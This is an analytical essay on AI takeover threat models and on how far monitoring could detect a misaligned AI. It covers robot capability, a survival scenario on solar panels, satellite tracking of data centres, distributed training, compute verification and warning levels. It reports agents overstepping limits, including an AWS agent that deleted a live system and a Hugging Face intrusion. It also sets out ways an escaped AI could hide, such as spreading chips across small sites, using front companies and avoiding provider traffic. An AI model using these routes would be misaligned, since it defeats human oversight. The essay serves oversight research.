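Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated the forecast with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, expects all this to take much longer. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. This is partly because of what Lee saw while reporting on earlier robots. After visiting a university where small delivery robots were bringing people lunch, Lee concluded that such robots would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company behind them was much bigger but its robots were still uncommon, although they had needed no major breakthrough in hardware.

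In their discussion, Cotra and Lee first disagree about what limits robots. Lee thinks current humanoids are far behind people at handling objects, because a human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Cotra suspects the main limit is the software controlling the robots, in which case better AI could make existing robots much more useful without any change to their hands. Lee accepts that robots with poor hands could do a lot if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

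Lee is more worried about repairs. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wore out every week, most companies would not want the robot. They could buy a simpler machine that did 90% of the job and pay a person to do the rest, so Lee expects robots and people to keep working together for a long time.

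The third dispute is about tacit knowledge, the skills people have but have never written down. Suppose everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know the settings and faults of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on this work because automating it is profitable, and that AIs may learn well enough to manage by trial and error. Lee is not sure that automation would pay so well, since factories have already automated most of the routine jobs. But the shortage of experienced workers makes it harder to build chip factories outside Taiwan, so a company that could replace their know-how would have an obvious market.

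Cotra also mentions a route that avoids humanoid robots. A very advanced AI might direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines. Lee thinks this could take decades, and neither gives a probability for it. If it worked, the number of robot factories would be a poor guide to how soon AIs could do without people, but the laboratories would still need people or robots to run them at first.

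Lee and Cotra are closer to agreeing on a weaker milestone, in which AIs still need human bodies but no longer need human expertise. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI would tell them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra suggests that thousands of people working alongside millions of robots might be enough, but Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the jobs are so spread out. For example, a mine in Chile would need someone on site if one of its tasks still required a person.

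Cotra's guess for today is also tens of millions, so they disagree about how far and how quickly that number will fall. Neither has a detailed count of the jobs involved.

### What robots can do so far

General-purpose language models have become much better at controlling robots since that conversation. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, an employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, the painting was very good.

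Progress since then has been fast. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), gives results for a real two-armed robot attempting 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% two months later. The newer model could also tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed.

In November, Artificial Analysis tested whether language models could control a simulated humanoid. Each model practised ten tasks, five times each, and kept the notes and code it had written. It then tried each task in ten new scenes. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But the models put only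 five dishes in a dishwasher rack across 90 attempts, and none of them ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

The best factory result is a proof of concept using Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model made for robots. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets and put them in the right containers 96% of the time. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving.

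A 96% success rate is good for sorting brackets but might not be good enough for repairing a power line. If a repair had 50 steps and the robot had a 96% chance of getting each one right, it would finish the job without a mistake only 13% of the time. A robot can pick up a bracket it drops, but a mistake with high-voltage equipment may destroy the robot and cause a second fault.

Grid maintenance also involves many tasks that none of these tests included. A crew has to find the fault, drive to it (perhaps in a storm), climb a pole or enter a substation, and replace a part that somebody else has made and delivered. Robots that struggle with laundry are a long way from doing this without help. The simulated humanoid is probably further away than the factory robots, since it did not face real friction, dirt or worn-out joints.

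It is much less clear how long the gap will last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, at about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens per success. Within a year, the best model would complete nine in ten if progress continued at the pace of the last three months, but only about a quarter at the average pace of the last two years. Playground evaluates robots commercially, and three months is a short period from which to predict a year.

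The recent results support Cotra's suspicion that software was limiting robots, since a newer model did much better on the same test, but they do not settle the argument about hands. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that DeepMind's previous robot model, using five-fingered hands, screwed in a light bulb only 36% of the time and tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time. It did better with simple grippers, succeeding nearly 90% of the time on tasks such as inserting a part precisely. That fits Lee's suggestion that people could adapt other machines to suit cruder hands. None of these results shows how many months a robot can work before it breaks, which was Lee's greater worry.

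### Could an AI survive on a few chips and solar panels?

An AI might not need to maintain the whole grid. In an online debate among safety researchers, one imagined that everybody on Earth had died, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new chip with a panel can run another copy of the AI. The robots also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another.

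The scenario's proposer argues that nothing essential would break for a long time. Solar panels work for about 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. Clumsy remotely controlled robots, which students can build for around $20,000, can already cook a meal. The growing population would eventually have to make chips, but it could use electron-beam machines, which draw very fine patterns on silicon and are much easier to build than the most advanced chip-making machines. They are too slow for commercial mass production, but an AI with no competitors could fill enormous warehouses with them.

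Another participant replied that power plants would fail within weeks or months without people, and that the grid might collapse within days, so the AI would lose electricity before it had time to build anything. This participant had overlooked that the AI would run on the solar panel, not the grid. When told this, they agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, although slowly and painfully. They still doubted whether the first AIs capable of this would fit on so few chips.

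The answer depends mostly on how much hardware the AI needs. A brilliant AI that ran on one chip could survive the loss of the grid quite easily, but current leading models are much larger. A one-terabyte model needs two eight-chip servers, which would draw at least 14 kilowatts if they used power at the same rate as those in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. A 400-watt solar panel might average a sixth of its maximum output across day and night, so the servers would need batteries and at least 200 panels, about as many as on a large shop's roof. To run 1% of OpenAI's December 2025 inference fleet, the AI would need about 7 megawatts, or more than 100,000 panels.

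A few copies of a large model could therefore survive on solar panels that were already installed, if the robots could connect the panels and keep them working. Those panels could not power the millions of AI workers that a big data centre can support. An AI that killed everyone would lose most of its workforce within days and would have to rebuild industry with whatever was left.

An AI could probably postpone the need for chip factories by using spare chips. If it ran 10,000 chips and each lasted six years, it would use up about 1,700 a year, while the world has many millions. Spare batteries, cooling pumps and robot joints might run out sooner, and the AI would need to know which parts to collect before they decayed.

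The scenario also assumes that the robots can do the scavenging. With robots like those of November 2026, an AI might be unable to remove a chip from a server without damaging it, and it would have only two robots to learn with. A cautious AI would have little reason to take that risk while people were still willing to keep the power on.

### Ruling people and doing without them

Separating killing everyone from holding power resolves much of the dispute about AIs' dependence on people. Cotra thinks AIs would need to be self-sufficient to cause human extinction, but also writes in Planned Obsolescence that they might take over the world and keep robust control of it while people still did essential physical work. The solar-panel scenario slightly weakens the claim about extinction, because a small group of AIs might survive with little more than stored parts and rebuild, but it doesn't affect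 the claim about control.

AI Impacts' argument is therefore a good reason to think that a rational AI would not kill everyone soon after gaining power, but a much weaker reason to think that people would remain in charge. Human rulers also depend on farmers, soldiers and electricians whose work they cannot do, and many have held power for decades.

The security of an AI's position would depend partly on how many workers it needed. If it needed tens of millions, as Cotra guesses it would today, it could not guard each one. It would have to keep an ordinary economy going, with food, homes, schools and hospitals for the workers and their families, and most people might never meet anyone knowingly working for it. Cotra and Lee also discuss the danger that, if the AI needed only thousands of workers, a small group of people it had coerced or who had willingly joined it might be enough to keep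 it running without the cooperation of society as a whole.

A smaller workforce could also make a strike more effective, since a few hundred people might be able to shut down equipment that nobody else knew how to repair. The strikers would lose that advantage if an AI could train replacements through an earpiece. The effectiveness of a strike would therefore depend on how easily the AI could replace each worker as well as how many it needed.

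An AI in control would probably want its own power plants, factories and robots eventually, so that it depended less on people. Workers might rebel, a war or an epidemic might kill them, and the AI's growth might require more labour than people could provide. But if people were already maintaining the grid and making chips, the AI could spend years obtaining its own infrastructure. It would not need to build in secret, because nobody would be able to stop it.

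### Who would do the building?

People may do most of the building first, for commercial reasons. Companies want robots to replace expensive labour and are short of chips and electricity, so an AI would not need to persuade them to automate.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Production had been doubling every six months, but from such a small base that the trend may not last. The tightest limit on production is the supply of precision gears for the robots' joints, which would have been enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry had bought any.

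Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, although converting a car plant could take less than a year. On that schedule, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. This assumes ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Very capable AIs, or robots that helped make other robots, might speed it up.

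Even the higher figures would not replace tens of millions of workers straight away. If each robot lasted three years, making 3 million a year could sustain 9 million robots, and making 10 million a year could sustain 30 million. Doubling each robot's working life would increase these totals as much as doubling the number of factories, which is why Lee's point about repairs matters. Robots could work longer hours than people, but some would have to maintain the others. Machines other than humanoids could also do the work, and manufacturers already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year.

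All of this would be visible. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to operate them. But this would be a real boom in the robot industry, with permits, customers and investors. Seeing the factories wouldn't show whether the AIs controlling the robots were misaligned, since people would build the same factories if the AIs were perfectly safe. If the AIs later turned out to be misaligned, people would already have built much of what they needed.

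The remaining construction might happen after the point of no return, as in the scenario of hacked robots in *Superintelligence Strategy*. People might then see every new power plant and factory and understand what it was for, but it would be too late to stop the takeover.

If an AI tried to build its own infrastructure while people could still stop it, the construction would be a useful warning. Cotra notes that an AI might manipulate or coerce people into providing infrastructure in secret, as happens in the AI 2027 scenario. The AI would be taking a considerable risk to get things that companies might soon build anyway. The risk would make more sense if the commercial boom ended, or if the AI expected its developer to replace it before those companies finished.

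## What can watching for new data centres detect, and what does it miss?

If a misaligned AI started building while people could still stop it, the construction would warn them only if somebody noticed it and worked out what it was for. Noticing is the easier part. Epoch AI uses satellite images and public documents to track 96 AI data centres with room for 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment, more than New York City's peak electricity demand.

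### From cooling fans to chips

A search for data centres usually begins with a lead from a company announcement, a news story or an older database. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, researchers at Epoch AI looked through satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

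From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory, except for the cooling equipment on its roof or around its walls, the rows of backup generators beside it, and a nearby electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful of these for estimating a site's power use, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat, which the site has to remove. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that researchers often have little other information about a site's power.

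The researchers then count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. Most US data centres need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name.

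The last step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

The researchers often don't know which chips a site contains, so they assume it has whatever its owner was buying at the time. The type of chip greatly affects how much compute a site gets from its power. The largest site by power, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply 1,037 MW to its computers, compared with 946 MW at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. But Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has 818,000 H100e and Colossus 2 has 1.1 million, which would give Colossus 2 about 50% more compute per megawatt.

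The model's results have been between 77% and 118% of the figures that Epoch AI could check them against, though in theory a site's real cooling capacity could be double or half the estimate. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. The researchers first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

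Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the first version of this map, which covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The researchers concentrate on the biggest sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024, so the rest of the compute is not necessarily secret. A data centre's absence from the best public map is not enough to make it suspicious.

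Satellite images are better for following construction than for finding sites from scratch or monitoring finished ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In one of its case studies, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Once a building has a roof, ordinary images reveal much less. A data centre would look the same from above whether its chips were serving customers or running copies of a misaligned AI.

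### Small sites and hidden ones

Smaller sites are harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites of three sizes. A site with 10,000 H100e uses about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

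An escaped AI could therefore run on 100 chips in each of 100 places without any of them looking unusual from above. If it put all 10,000 chips in one new building, satellites would have a good chance of spotting the building, unless the AI or its helpers had worked to hide it.

Hiding a large site is difficult but possible. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents at the bottom of the sea. Supplying power and cooling would be feasible, and the waste heat would probably be undetectable from above except in calm, shallow water. Construction would be much easier to detect, because only a few large shipyards can make suitable pressure vessels and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables.

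Repairs would be an even bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work about once every three hours, and technicians have to fix many such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely put a secret data centre underground or disguise it as a factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e either. They get a rough upper limit by estimating how many AI chips are unaccounted for. Researchers have traced about 78% of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them and could probably trace much of the rest, which leaves on the order of a million. Small companies are probably using most of these for ordinary work, but a misaligned AI would need far fewer than a million to run a large workforce.

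### Who the methods were meant to catch

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance with an AI treaty, including looking for buildings. A country can use five of them without a suspect's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two need new chips that report their location or raise an alarm when somebody uses them in a forbidden way.

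All ten are meant to catch a government or company breaking an agreement by training a model it promised not to train or having a data centre it promised not to have. A misaligned AI on its developer's own computers would be doing neither. The authorities would already know about the data centre, the company would be entitled to use the chips, and the training would be over. Wasil and colleagues leave detecting unauthorised use of finished models to future work.

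Some of the ten methods could still help. For example, a bank might notice an escaped AI's payments, and inspectors might find evidence of sabotage in a developer's records. But they would do so by examining how people and AI systems behaved, not by looking for new buildings.

### Training without a big data centre

Developers may not always need a large site, even for training. Chips that train a model together usually sit close together because they exchange huge amounts of data. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models a developer that splits training among many small sites to avoid regulation. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends out a compressed record of the changes. The sites average these changes and continue training.

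Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that each site has at most 16 H100e, the largest cluster that would escape registration under a treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each site's internet connection runs at 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre, and the developer has up to two years.

Dividing the work wastes some of it, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. The sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. The last column of the table allows for both problems by giving the amount of computation that would produce an equally good model in a single, well-planned data centre.

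| Target (operations) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

These targets match the limit in the proposed treaty and the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and a Californian law. Reaching the first two would be surprisingly cheap. The third is much less attractive, since it would cost over 120 times as much as the second for a model equivalent to one trained with about three times as much computation. Even that model would be equivalent to one trained with less than a twentieth of the computation that went into Grok 4.

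The results for thousands of sites are also uncertain. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. That range easily covers two sites but falls far short of 4,706.

Rahman thinks that limiting internet speeds or monitoring traffic would do little to stop such a project, because each site could run on less bandwidth than the average US household has and could disguise its traffic. The recommended countermeasures are a register of chips and their locations, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and compulsory registration for any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. Without the memory rule, a site could use 50 older A100 chips, which count as fewer than 16 H100e but have three times the memory of 16 H100s. The rule would raise the cost of a 10²⁵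 FLOP run by about half.

Whistleblowers would be especially useful against a large network, since people have to install and maintain the machines at every site. A misaligned AI would face this problem too, because it would have to hire or deceive those people.

But an AI that only wanted to run more copies of itself would not need to train anything. A trained model needs enough chips to hold its weights, and copies in different cities can work together by sending one another text. If a machine fails, only the copies on that machine stop. The two sites in the first row of the table have 32 H100s in total and would take almost 800 years to repeat Grok 4's training run at the same rate, but either could run a one-terabyte model immediately. Together they could support about 480 AI workers by Epoch AI's median conversion, or 32 to 224 on long tasks. Neither site would be large enough to require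 registration under the proposed treaty.

### A building boom as cover

Companies are now building so many data centres that another one attracts little attention. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, reports that 831 sites were under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, with a combined capacity of 23.1 GW. That is an average of 28 MW each. A site with 10,000 H100e would be about a third of that size and add only 0.04% to the total capacity. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center listed 398 operating data centres in Virginia alone, with 287 more planned or under construction.

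Many legitimate projects also look strange. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes developers requesting electricity for "phantom" data centres that they have no firm plans to build. At its first Colossus site in Memphis, xAI had 35 gas turbines when its permits covered 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. AI companies often keep secret which sites they rent. So if a misaligned AI used a front company to build a data centre with an unnamed tenant and an odd power supply, the company might look like any other ambitious developer.

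An AI could also get someone to convert an existing building. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. GlobeSt reports that its power was due to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, and an increase that large would be hard to miss. But if an owner replaced old servers with AI chips and stayed within the existing power and cooling limits, there might be nothing new to see from outside.

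False alarms are a serious problem because there are so many innocent sites. Suppose that one of the 831 sites belonged to a misaligned AI, and that analysts had a 90% chance of flagging it but also flagged 5% of the innocent ones. They would have about 42 sites to investigate, each with only a 2% chance of being the AI's. Inspectors could visit them all, but they would need to know what to look for, because the AI's site would have the same chips and cables as any other.

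### What is silence worth?

If people watch carefully for suspicious construction and find none, they should feel safer only to the extent that a takeover attempt was likely to involve construction.

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that an attempt is under way. Let *s* be the share of possible attempts that need new construction, and *d* the chance that watchers detect this construction and recognise it as suspicious. If there are no false alarms, the probability that an attempt is under way and nobody raises an alarm is *p*(1 − *sd*). The total probability of no alarm is 1 − *psd*. Dividing the first by the second gives the risk that remains after no alarm:

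*p*(1 − *sd*) ÷ (1 − *psd*)

The table starts from a risk of 10%. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p*, *s* or *d*.

| Share of attempts that need construction | Risk left if *d* = 50% | Risk left if *d* = 90% | Risk left if *d* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 8.2% |

If 90% of takeover attempts need new construction and watchers have a 90% detection rate, finding no sign of an attempt cuts the estimated risk from 10% to 2.1%. If only 20% of attempts need construction, the same result cuts the risk to 8.4%. Even perfect detection would then cut it only to 8.2%, so better satellites would help little.

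A detection rate of 90% may also be too high. The researchers who look for data centres are good at finding large buildings, but *d* also depends on whether they recognise that a building is suspicious. If they found 90% of the relevant sites but recognised only a tenth of those as suspicious, *d* would be 9%. The remaining risk would then be 9.3%, even if 90% of attempts needed construction.

False alarms would not change how strongly a lack of alarms counts as evidence against an attempt, provided they were equally common whether or not one was under way. But with dozens of odd-looking sites to investigate at any time, officials would seldom have no alarms, and they might get used to alarms that turned out to be nothing.

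Watching might also lower *s*. An AI that knew about the satellites would have a reason to stay on existing computers, so people could infer less about its intentions from an absence of construction. Watching could still be worthwhile, because an AI that avoided building would have to rely on chips that people owned and could switch off.

### Where watching still works

Satellites are well suited to finding secret state AI projects. A government can silence its staff and refuse inspections, but it can't easily hide a power supply for hundreds of thousands of chips. Such a project could produce a misaligned AI that no outsider had tested, so it would be worth finding even if the AI never built anything.

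Watchers could also get early notice of very large training runs. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that the largest run two years later might use 2.5 million H100e. At Colossus 2's power use per H100e, that much computing power would need about 2.1 GW. The sites that Epoch AI was following took, or expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, so a government watching construction could have a year or more to ask questions. It would not get this notice if a developer trained the model in data centres that were already running.

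A third use is to catch an AI that has gained an early foothold and wants to expand. Suppose an AI had 10,000 rented H100e and wanted a million of its own. It would need about 850 MW for the computers and around $32 billion, at the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses in its cost estimates. Even during a boom, a new developer with that much money and no known backers would attract attention. The AI could rent more chips instead, but cloud companies could then investigate such an enormous customer and cut it off.

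Researchers who study treaty verification propose using satellites alongside other methods. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect methods so that they cover one another's gaps, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends using images together with other sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining images with inspections of suspicious sites, and also covers checks on how known data centres are used.

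The argument that a takeover could happen without construction is therefore a reason not to treat a lack of unexplained building sites as proof of safety, but it doesn't undermine these proposals as a whole.

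## What signs would remain if nothing new were built?

A misaligned AI that ran only on existing computers would still leave records, because its copies would use chips, exchange data and cost money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the search for undeclared data centres from accounting for everything that declared ones do. Satellites and power monitoring help to find undeclared sites, but an AI on existing computers would show up, if at all, in the checks on declared ones.

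### Accounting for known chips

Companies would first declare which models, data and code their large clusters had run. Inspectors would then check that the declarations were accurate and complete.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft aimed at agreements between rival governments, describes how inspectors could do this without seeing a company's secrets. Devices on the network cables would record what went into and out of the servers. The company would keep the recordings and give the inspectors a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the recording. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the company would load the matching recordings into a sealed computer with no outside connection. That computer would repeat the work and report only whether the work matched the declaration.

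Inspectors could learn a lot from a small sample. If 1% of the recordings were false, and every check of a false one exposed it, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 300 would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 0.1% were false, they would need about 3,000. They would also have to make sure that the recordings covered all the work the chips had done, for example by comparing the declared total with an estimate based on electricity use.

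Very little of this exists yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but technical checks need much more research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a recording device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that methods for proving how a company trained a model need roughly five to ten more years of work.

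The accounting is also meant for large projects that use thousands of chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that smaller projects could fall within the margin of error of power sensors, and that few people might know about them. A misaligned AI running on two eight-chip servers would be far too small for this system to detect.

Some proposals aim only to confirm that a cluster is running finished models and not training new ones. The simplest versions rely on the fact that chips exchange far more data during training than during inference. Some researchers doubt that current prototypes would slow training much. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, and making the attempts is itself inference. Repeating a model's work also doesn't always give exactly the same result, so current prototypes cannot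 account for about 1% of the output. Judging by its title, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses this problem.

But even a perfect check of this kind would miss most of the danger considered here, because a misaligned AI acting from existing computers would be doing inference. Inspectors would need to know what the model was being used for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about banned research, and adds that inference needs so few chips that inspectors would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident.

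The accounts would also balance if an AI served its own goals through its assigned work. Inspectors would then have to judge whether the model was safe, and how well they could judge this would depend on their tests.

### Traces that outsiders could see

*Signals in the Noise*, by Sarah Bollinger and colleagues, examines what people outside AI companies and governments could detect from public information. It draws on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source investigation. The paper considers two kinds of threat. In one, an agent escapes from its developer and gathers computing power and money. In the other, an agent has legitimate access inside an institution and gradually goes beyond what people intended, like a military supply system that begins moving equipment based on its own assessment of threats.

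Bollinger and colleagues consider the second threat more urgent because it needs no new abilities. They cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that responded to a routine bug in December 2025 by deleting and rebuilding a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

They list 12 traces and rate each for how feasible it is to observe and how much it would help:

| Feasibility | High value | Medium value | Low value |
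|---|---|---|---|
| High | Conversations that users share; work far beyond what a task needs | Procurement and budget records; public code; incident databases | |
| Medium | Traffic to companies that run models; explanations that obscure what an agent is doing | Suppliers' security; recurring habits in how agents set up systems; unusual chains of decisions | Round-the-clock activity |
| Low | Unexpected connections or copies (high feasibility if regulators have access) | | |

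These ratings are informed guesses, since there is no confirmed loss of control to test them against. The best evidence is for shared conversations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users posted publicly between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. People choose which conversations to post, so these figures do not show how common such behaviour is, and the rise may only reflect more people using agents and posting about them.

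The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which happened after the paper came out, fits one of these signs, an AI doing far more than its task needs. But Hugging Face could see only the attack, and OpenAI had the records showing why it was happening.

### Is traffic to a few providers the best place to look?

Bollinger and colleagues' strongest claim is about monitoring traffic to inference providers, the companies that run models for customers. An agent needs a model for every step of its reasoning, and leading models run mostly in a few companies' data centres. One cybersecurity director they interviewed called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

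This works best for an agent that runs elsewhere but sends its requests to a commercial model. The provider could see which account was paying, how much it used and, unless the customer had switched off logging, what the requests contained. An outside observer would see much less, perhaps only that a computer had connected to the provider. Millions of ordinary programs do that every day, so the paper acknowledges that traffic volume alone is not a reliable signal.

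An AI with its own copy of a model would not need a provider. *Signals in the Noise* says that when an agent runs an openly published model on local hardware, the traces visible from outside are "close to zero". Interviewees were not very worried about this, because models that fit on consumer computers reason poorly. But the same cybersecurity director said a leading model needs at least 8 to 16 chips, which would take a small server room rather than a data centre. The best open models are only some months behind the best private ones.

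The claim also fails for an AI that its developer runs internally, because the AI's requests may never leave the company's network. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the models were running on OpenAI's own computers, so someone watching traffic to OpenAI from outside would probably have noticed nothing.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most useful data are private, including companies' internal logs. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily, and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get them. Another, who had worked on detecting attacks, said of a years-long effort to flag unusual behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Provider traffic is therefore a good place for providers to look for signs of an AI takeover attempt, but outsiders relying on public information could easily miss one.

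### A scale of warning levels

Scattered signs are more useful if people have agreed what they mean. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to track developing threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only appeared correct in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. Six warning levels describe how far the evidence has gone:

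- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any of the indicators.
- **Level 1:** they appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, with evidence such as three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm.
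- **Level 5:** control mechanisms have failed, attempts to correct the AI do not work, and there is large-scale harm with few ways to contain it.

The main benefit would be speed, because a company that had decided in advance what to do at level 3 would spend less time arguing when the evidence arrived.

But the levels can be hard to apply. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, which suggests level 1, yet it involved a real company's servers and did measurable harm, which suggests level 4. Level 5 is too late to be a warning, because by then people have already lost control. An AI that behaved well until people could no longer stop it might cause no incidents before then, so the recorded level could stay low while the danger grew.

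### Identity checks on cloud customers

An AI that rented chips would need an account with a cloud company. Banks have to verify who their customers are, and some researchers want cloud companies to do the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim for the US government to require such checks for advanced AI development.

Checks on customers who rent chips could reveal that a customer did not exist, that several accounts belonged to the same customer, or that a company with no obvious business was renting thousands of chips. AI systems have had difficulty passing identity checks, and every model the UK AI Security Institute tested in 2025 failed a simple one. Checks would reveal much less if the customer were a real person working for the AI, although investigators could then question that person.

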